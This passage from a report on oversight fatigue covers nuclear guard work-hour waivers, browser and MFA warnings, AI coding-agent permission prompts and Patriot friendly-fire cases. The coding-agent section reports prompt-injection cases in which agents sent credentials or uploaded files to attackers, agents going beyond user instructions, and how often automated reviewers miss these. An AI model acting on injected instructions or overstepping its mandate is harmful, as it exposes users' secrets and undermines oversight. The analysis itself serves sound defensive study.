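| Limit for a security officer on 12-hour shifts | Normal operation | First 60 days of an increased threat |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Hours in any 48 | 26 | 26 |
| Hours in any 7 days | 72 | 72 |
| Break between shifts | usually 10 hours | usually 10 hours |
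| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 34 hours in any 9 days |
| Long-term limit | on average, 3 days off a week or at most 54 hours a week | none |

During an increased threat, an officer could therefore work six 12-hour shifts a week for more than eight weeks. The plant may need every officer it has, and the NRC evidently judged that using tired officers is better than leaving posts empty. But the limits are loosest when an attack is most likely, and fatigue accumulates over weeks of such shifts. None of the limits restricts how many alarms an operator must assess in an hour.

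Plants had already won more flexibility in ordinary times. The original rule required a minimum number of days off. In August 2010, according to the NRC's *Petitions For Rulemaking*, Erik Erb and 91 co-signers asked the agency to reduce this minimum for security officers on 12-hour shifts. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked instead for a limit of 54 hours a week, averaged over three months. The NRC (2011) reports complaints that the requirement made managing fatigue too complex and inflexible. The NRC accepted the 54-hour limit as an alternative but required it to be averaged over at most six weeks, which prevents a plant from offsetting two exhausting months with a quiet one. An officer with three days off a week works four 12-hour shifts, or 48 hours, so the 54-hour average allows an eighth more work.

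### How a plant waives the limits

A plant can waive most of the limits for an individual without asking the NRC, under the procedure in eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*. To waive them for a security officer, either a security shift manager or a senior site manager must first decide that the waiver is necessary to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the officer face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor considers the officer's hours over at least the past 14 days, the time of day and the harm a lapse could do, and decides whether the work needs special conditions. The plant must record why it needed the waiver and why it considered the officer fit.

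Plants must, as far as practicable, limit waivers to circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled. A colleague's sudden illness would qualify more easily than a vacancy that has been open for months. In one example in NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, a plant uses a waiver to keep an officer on for a second full shift, which would mean 24 hours on duty if shifts last 12 hours.

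The waiver is itself a human review and can be rubber-stamped. The supervisor works for the plant that needs the post filled, and refusing a waiver means finding someone else at short notice. Tired people may also say they feel fine, particularly if they want the overtime. To counter this, the procedure requires written reasons and a yearly review, in which the plant must look at everyone who received more than one waiver and judge whether it has enough staff. A plant that grants waivers routinely will at least have a record of doing so. The EU limit applies only "normally", and an airport that keeps its screeners at the screen for half an hour does not have to record it.

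The limits also do not apply during a declared plant emergency, and the NRC can suspend them in writing for security staff when national defence and security require it. Neither exception requires an individual assessment.

### The exemptions of 2020

When COVID-19 reached the United States, the NRC expected that illness and quarantine might leave plants without enough qualified staff. At the end of March 2020, Ho Nieh, the director of its reactor regulation office, sent letters offering plants temporary exemptions from the work-hour limits. According to Power Magazine, a plant had to show that the pandemic had affected its staffing and that it could no longer meet the limits. It also had to use alternative fatigue controls, which allowed up to 86 hours of work in seven days, instead of the usual 72, and 12-hour shifts for up to 14 days in a row.

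The NRC approved the first exemption, for Exelon's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, on 3 April, one day after the company applied, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Pa. Nuclear Power Plant Gets First NRC Work-Hour Exemption* (2020). By 23 April, seven plants had exemptions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020). Deciding this quickly made sense if a plant might lose much of its staff within days, but it left little time to examine whether each plant needed relief.

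The NRC kept granting emergency exemptions from its work-hour limits for more than a year. In August 2020 it exempted the FitzPatrick and Point Beach plants, according to its *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2020). In October it granted another exemption to Point Beach and one to the Cook plant, according to a later NRC notice. In December it granted 68 pandemic exemptions of several kinds, some of which covered working hours at Exelon plants. Limerick and other plants received work-hour exemptions in April 2021, a year after Limerick's first, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Issues More COVID-19 Related Regs Exemptions to Nuke Plants* (2021).

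These numbers measure how often plants obtained permission to exceed the limits, not how often staff worked the extra hours. A cautious manager might have applied early and never used the exemption.

The exemptions' effect on alertness is unknown. In *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption*, the NRC said it believed the alternative controls would give reasonable assurance of safety, and it kept the right to withdraw an exemption. In an update, the NRC (2021) said that inspectors were looking at plants' use of overtime. Neither document measures the effect, and there seems to be no published comparison of errors, missed alarms or fatigue between plants with and without exemptions.

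Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to show whether guards became less alert. The NRC could have learned more by having plants insert test alarms during normal shifts and comparing operators' responses under ordinary and extended hours.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to make some of this flexibility permanent. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would add an exception for periods when outside conditions, such as a hurricane, require staff to stay on site. The law firm Pillsbury explains that plants could then use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days without repeatedly requesting waivers. Supervisors could also do some fatigue assessments by video if a trained person was with the employee. Nieh, by then the NRC's chairman, said in an NRC press release (2026) that the wider package would remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security.

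A standing exception with conditions set in advance is probably better than one drafted in the first weeks of a crisis. The proposal would also end plants' annual fatigue management reports to the NRC, which include how often they waived the limits. The agency would then depend more on its inspectors to notice when waivers had become routine at a plant.

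## Security warnings and approval prompts: friction in computer security

Limits on hours and pace give reviewers time to examine each item, but do not make them use it. Software designers often add friction for that purpose. The program stops the user before a risky step, such as opening a suspicious website, approving a login or letting an AI program delete files, and waits for an answer. Unlike a baggage screener, the user usually wants the step to go ahead, so every objection interrupts their own work.

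### Browser warnings

When a browser detects possible danger, it covers the page with a warning, and the user can leave or click through. In 2013 Chrome and Firefox showed three main kinds. Malware and phishing warnings appeared for sites on a list that Google maintained, and they were almost always right. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity. This could mean that an attacker was intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner had misconfigured the server or let a certificate expire.

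*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million real warnings, using data those users shared with the browser makers. The table shows the percentage of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers have changed since, but at the time the figures contradicted a common belief that users ignore nearly all warnings. In an earlier laboratory study, 80% of participants using Firefox clicked through a similar SSL warning. More than 40% of the study's participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

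Like any approval rate, a click-through rate doesn't distinguish careless approvals from sound ones. Someone who clicks through a warning about a site they know well may have judged the risk correctly. Response times are more revealing. In Chrome, 47% of users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users were also quickest with the most common error, which made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings. They clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which made up 18% of warnings. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, although the errors differ in more than frequency.

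Technical skill did not seem to help. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. The Linux users may have felt more confident that they could handle the risk.

Chrome's designers added a second click to its malware and phishing warnings to deter people from continuing. Firefox required only one, yet Chrome's users clicked through more often. Firefox's SSL warning required three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the last step completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through any remaining steps. They did not vary the number of clicks in an experiment, so differences between the browsers or their users could have hidden a small effect.

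Part of the gap in click-through rates between the two SSL warnings arises because Firefox could store a user's acceptance of a site, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Suppose a user turns back from one faulty site but accepts a second and visits it nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%).

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice stand out. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of users who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone in 2014, that share rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign largely failed at its other goal, helping users understand the threat, so it worked mostly by making the safe response the easy one. A user who turns back because of a prominent button may not have examined anything either. That is acceptable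 on the web, where turning back usually does little harm, but baggage screening cannot make rejection the easy response to every bag.

### How repetition wears a warning down

Habituation could explain the quick clicks on common errors, but Akhawe and Felt had too little data on most individuals to track how each person's responses changed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that did track individuals.

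In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days and rated how serious security warnings were. A camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and 20 others four times with a different look each time, such as a red background or a short animation. Activity in brain regions that process images fell as warnings repeated. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

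The second experiment measured decisions, because people who look at a warning less closely may still decide correctly. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Every weekday they had to install and rank three apps. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card. A quiz had confirmed that the students knew the four things. About 37% of the warnings included one of them.

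Fifty-five of the students always saw the same warning design, and their refusal rate for forbidden apps fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. The other 47 saw a different design every time, and their rate fell only from 87% to 76%. All the students knew the rule and had been told they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps, so ignorance does not explain either decline.

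It is unclear how long the benefit would last. The researchers had prepared 16 designs and brought in a different set of four every four days, but refusals still became less common. In their statistical model, each additional warning lowered the log odds of refusal by 0.027 with the fixed design and by 0.012 with the changing one. If both trends continued, the changing warnings would lose as much of their effect as the fixed ones after 2.25 times as many warnings, or just under seven weeks instead of three at the students' pace.

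A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next forbidden app, though this estimate is imprecise. This suggests that showing fewer warnings may help, in addition to varying them.

Habituated users may also miss a change in what a warning is about. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. This matters most for prompts that look the same every time but concern different actions.

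### Login requests and number matching

Many organisations protect accounts with multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires something beyond a password. In one common form, an app on the user's phone shows a request after someone enters the correct password, and the user taps "approve". An attacker who has stolen the password can therefore trigger these requests. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how attackers exploit this by bombarding the user with requests, a technique known as "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing".

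In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems by using repeated approval requests. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web and then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. The attacker had reportedly also messaged the contractor while posing as Uber's IT staff.

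Repeated approval requests can succeed even without fatigue. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every later request had the same 1% chance, an attacker who sent 50 would succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice, some users would never accept, and others might give in sooner just to stop the notifications.

A simple approval request looks much the same whether the user or an attacker is logging in, so the user has to remember whether they have just entered a password. With number matching, the user must type the number shown on the login screen into the app. During an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the user cannot see it. If the number has two digits, a user who types digits at random to stop the notifications would approve the attacker's login only about once in 100 tries.

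Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023. No published trial seems to have measured how much it reduces break-ins, so the case for it rests mainly on how it works. That case is strong when an attacker sends repeated requests without contacting the user, because even a tired or careless user cannot easily approve the attacker's login.

The attacker can still phone the user, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number. A fake login page can also pass the password to the real site and show the user the number that comes back. CISA (2022) therefore recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant MFA, such as physical security keys. A security key responds only to the genuine site's address, so the user does not have to recognise a fake page.

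Refused requests can also help security teams detect stolen passwords. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), from the Western Australian government, notes that the request comes only after the password has been accepted. An unexpected request may therefore mean that someone has stolen the password. CISA advises security teams to investigate refusals. A user who taps "deny" and tells nobody keeps the attacker out for the moment, but the password remains compromised.

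### Delay and information

An extra click or a countdown only delays users, who can get past it without learning anything about the risk. Number matching also takes a few seconds, but it stops attackers by requiring whoever approves the login to enter a number that normally only the person at the login screen has.

Many designs fall in between. GitHub, a site for storing code, makes users type a project's name before deleting it. Typing the name can alert someone who is about to delete the wrong project. But the name is displayed whether or not the project is the right one, so a person can copy it without thinking. Copying a number from the approval request would have the same weakness. A step like this can block a careless approval only if the required information is missing or different when something is wrong.

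Another form of friction is meant to reduce automation bias by making people think before they see an AI system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and found the AI less useful. Committing to an answer early may therefore make people defer less without making them better at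 telling good advice from bad.

### Permission prompts for AI coding agents

AI coding agents write code, run commands and change files for a developer. Anthropic's Claude Code at first read files freely but asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Its typical user was a developer who could judge such requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this user must pursue their own goal while checking whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe.

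Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates do not prove rubber-stamping, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, but they may have done so because they would do the job differently, so the rejections are weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

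Anthropic also ran a study that in effect gave each participant a single test threat. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

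The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. People who approve quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline could come from a change in who was still being tested rather than from fatigue. Without the testers' false alarm rate, the results cannot show whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to interrupt the work. Still, a hit rate of 13.6% on clearly dangerous commands leaves little reason to trust routine approvals as a safeguard.

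Some approval prompts leave out information that even an attentive reviewer would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command, such as one that runs a script called setup.py, but not what the command would do to the user's files. A user who approves that command allows whatever code the script contains.

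In 80 of the reports, users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. This seems to be common. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Friction that people can switch off may leave them less protected than a milder version they would have kept.

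### Sandboxes and automated approval

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so fewer of its actions need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries, one that confines the agent's changes to the project's folder and one that restricts its network connections to approved destinations. Each depends on the other, because an agent with free network access could send secret files to an attacker, and one with free access to files could tamper with the system and escape the network restriction.

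Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to see 100 would now see 16. The figure does not show whether developers examine those 16 more carefully. For actions inside its boundaries, though, the sandbox restricts the agent whether or not anyone is paying attention.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 repetitions, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. Automated checks on the agent's behaviour did not help, because the instruction appeared to come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have worked.

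Sandboxes have gaps as well. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and some add-ons run outside it. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent in Claude Cowork, a related product, upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the transfer because Anthropic's servers were an approved destination.

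Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project, which the user can undo. The model checks everything else in two stages, first with a quick check that errs towards blocking, then with more careful reasoning about whatever the first stage flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

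On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, they missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some code without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

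Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people. The testers approved 800 of those and stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands to 943. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

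### From approving to watching

Experienced users had already been moving away from approving every step. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports that new users interrupted about 5% of work steps, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

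That may be a better use of their attention, but the figures do not show that it makes them safer. People interrupt agents for many reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical details, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if a command has already deleted a database. Anthropic calls this way of working fallible, because users must be skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. It expects this to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

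### Fewer prompts, and what they leave out

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and models a tiring reviewer to show that asking about more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Hit rates from Anthropic's test show roughly how. Suppose a system asks about every command in a long session, and after more than 50 prompts the reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones. If a system asked about only a few commands, including 90% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer might catch those at the early hit rate of 17%. That would stop 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, of all dangerous commands, three times as many. This assumes that the number of prompts causes the whole difference in hit rates. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, the claim that people review less closely as requests accumulate is still a hypothesis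 to test.

Filtering also makes dangerous actions more common among the remaining prompts. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a filter that flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones will flag about five in 1,000, and roughly one in six of those will be dangerous. Experiments on rare targets suggest that, at that rate, reviewers will catch more of the dangerous actions they see. But the filter lets the other 17% of dangerous actions through without review. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes things worse for someone who would have examined every command carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

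Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts because they let agents work unattended for longer. It also compares auto mode with prompts as people answer them now, not with fewer, better ones. Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or less risky work.

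Independent tests have also found weaknesses in automated review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which, when instructions were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built these attacks to find failures, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. However, a weakness in a shared filter affects everyone who relies on it, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

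Number matching doesn't directly solve the problem for the prompts that remain. It works for logins because a user who is really logging in sees a number that an attacker's victim doesn't, but a developer sees dangerous and harmless commands on the same screen and can approve either. Better prompts could show the consequences of a command, since a request to delete 4,000 files outside the project is easier to judge than the command that would do it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some, as well as saving checkpoints so that developers can undo an agent's mistakes. Developers would then need to catch fewer problems in advance, although restoring a checkpoint can't undo the disclosure of a password that the agent has already sent to someone else.

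## Patriot air defence: human checks after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery, which defends against aircraft and missiles, can undo a mistaken launch only by aborting the missile during its short flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three men aboard. The Army and Air Force then tried several ways to make human checks on the system more effective, but each one reduced speed or flexibility or required more training.

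### How a battery decides what to shoot at

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the software classifies the track from its speed, location and flight path. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends an aircraft a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. An aircraft that does not answer may still be friendly, because its transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

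Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list four modes that divide the work between crew and software:

| Mode | What the software does | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows data on each track | Decide whether the track is friendly, hostile or unknown |
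| Automatic identification | Labels each track | Decide whether to engage |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Labels tracks and ranks the threats | Order each launch |
| Automatic engagement | Labels tracks and launches at threats | Nothing, unless it wants to stop a launch |

In semi-automatic mode, a distracted crew launches nothing. In automatic mode, a distracted crew has in effect approved every launch.

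John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, which the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were unlikely to be among Safeguard's targets, but Patriot covers crowded lower airspace, where mistakes are much easier to make. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

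That restriction ended in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time to control each engagement. The number of Scuds they hit is disputed, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of automation in air defence and unsuccessfully urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

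### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery on its display. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, it fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

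The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of which originated outside the control station. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted the definition. The inquiry thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had also never received the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, but those codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

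The crew also had little information about the surrounding airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if it had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

The crew made a check that could have stopped the launch, so this was not quite rubber-stamping. But the check was not independent. The software had already treated the lack of an IFF response as a sign of a missile, so asking again mostly repeated the same evidence. Waiting would have been a better test, as the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust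 the system, and waiting could get a crew killed if the target was a real anti-radiation missile.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles hit the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning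 to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. In Hawley's account, the missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's jet instead. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, however, says the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, checking the aircraft's identity more closely would not have helped, because the crew needed to ask whether the track represented anything at all.

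An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the decision to engage a wrongly identified track. They do not say which incidents, but the description fits the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew had a minute to decide. It does not fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the software launched by itself after an order that no one had meant as permission to fire.

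### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and hit eight of them and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

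Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes, or nearly one in five, although there were 41,000 sorties and so only about one mistake for every 20,000. A crew that had watched the software handle thousands of friendly aircraft correctly had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it classified a target as a missile. The board found that operators had nevertheless learned to trust the software in a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks, so the Army had taught them automation bias.

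The board also criticised Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF that crews relied on, which had performed very poorly in the war. The military already knew of this weakness from many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### What each safeguard costs in time

A simple formula shows how little time there is for extra checks. If a ballistic missile follows the most efficient path to a target at distance R, and air resistance and the time its engine burns are ignored, its flight lasts

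t = √(2R/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 150 kilometres this gives about 175 seconds, and for 300 kilometres about 250. Suppose that the radar and software need 60 seconds to detect and classify the 150-kilometre missile, and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it. That leaves 75 seconds for all human decisions.

Commanders kept launchers on standby in the hope of getting a pause for thought, although returning a launcher to ready takes part of those 75 seconds. The pause was tied to the launcher rather than the track, and the order to make ready required no statement about the target. Number matching for logins, by contrast, requires information that a careless user lacks. In automatic mode, the routine order to make a launcher ready also became permission to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have given operators a second look at a particular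 track while the launchers stayed ready.

**Approval from higher command.** After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller for each launch. This step adds delay, but the controller may know where friendly aircraft are when an isolated battery does not. However, a battery needs a working communications link to request approval, and the crew that shot down the Tornado could barely reach its own battalion.

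In Hawley's view, the new rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can. Patriot made no further launches in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the absence of further accidents is weak evidence of whether the rule worked. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

Suppose the rule had applied from the start of the war, preventing a share x of the two mistaken engagements but letting through a share y of the nine missiles because approval came too late. It would have saved 2x aircraft and let 9y missiles through. If one missile getting through is as bad as losing one aircraft, the rule is worthwhile only if y is less than 2x/9. Even a rule that prevented both mistakes would have to let through fewer than two of the nine missiles (22%). The two harms are rarely equal, though. A missile may land in empty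 desert, but commanders in 2003 also feared chemical warheads.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army did add oversight of engagement decisions. More crew control works well against a single doubtful track, but not against a massed attack. If six missiles arrive together and each needs 20 seconds of thought, the crew needs 120 seconds but has only 75. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation, and warns that a crew that distrusts the software too much will also lose.

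Some of the other proposals would take no time from the Patriot crew. The British inquiry recommended that planners coordinate the use of airspace better. Its reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off as well as on the ground, and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look like threats. They also have drawbacks, since corridors restrict pilots, and a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile could exclude a type that nobody expected Iraq to have.

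**Training crews to doubt the system.** In 2004 the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley, whose laboratory investigated the shoot-downs, led the Army's internal effort to improve operators' vigilance. Trainees began to practise situations like those of 2003. Instructors encouraged them to question the software's labels and showed them how to query the system for evidence.

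Patriot crews need to learn how to check the software's judgement. A crew that has learned only to be suspicious will launch less readily at everything, including real missiles, without getting better at telling missiles from aircraft. It can get better at this if it knows which data would distinguish a missile from a descending jet. The crew needs a few seconds to check those data, and far longer to learn what to look for. Hawley wants operators to work through many difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the software. The main requirements are therefore instructors' time and keeping trained people in the job, long before an attack.

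### What Hawley found in 2017

After the 1991 war, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of Patriot crews, apparently believing that an automated system needs less skilled operators. Hawley argues that it needs more skilled ones, because a crew that intervenes only when something unusual happens has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions, and gets little practice at doing so during ordinary operation.

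Fourteen years after the shoot-downs, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But the Army had not made training substantially longer, and most of the new material was added to old courses. An Army board had criticised the earlier training for relying on "rote drills", and he considered this only partly corrected. The Army had not adopted the new methods that he and others recommended. It also routinely rotated operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient, so each new group had to relearn the lessons of 2003.

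Hawley therefore describes a reform that was left incomplete more than one that faded. The clearest sign of its limits was that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when crews faced something they had not practised. He gives no numbers, and because he advocated longer training, he is not a neutral judge of whether the Army did enough. But he had better access than almost any outsider, and his earlier warnings had proved right. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

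He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He considers it unreasonable, in many respects, to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they must stay vigilant for long periods and constantly understand the wider situation. He also writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

### The Navy's approach

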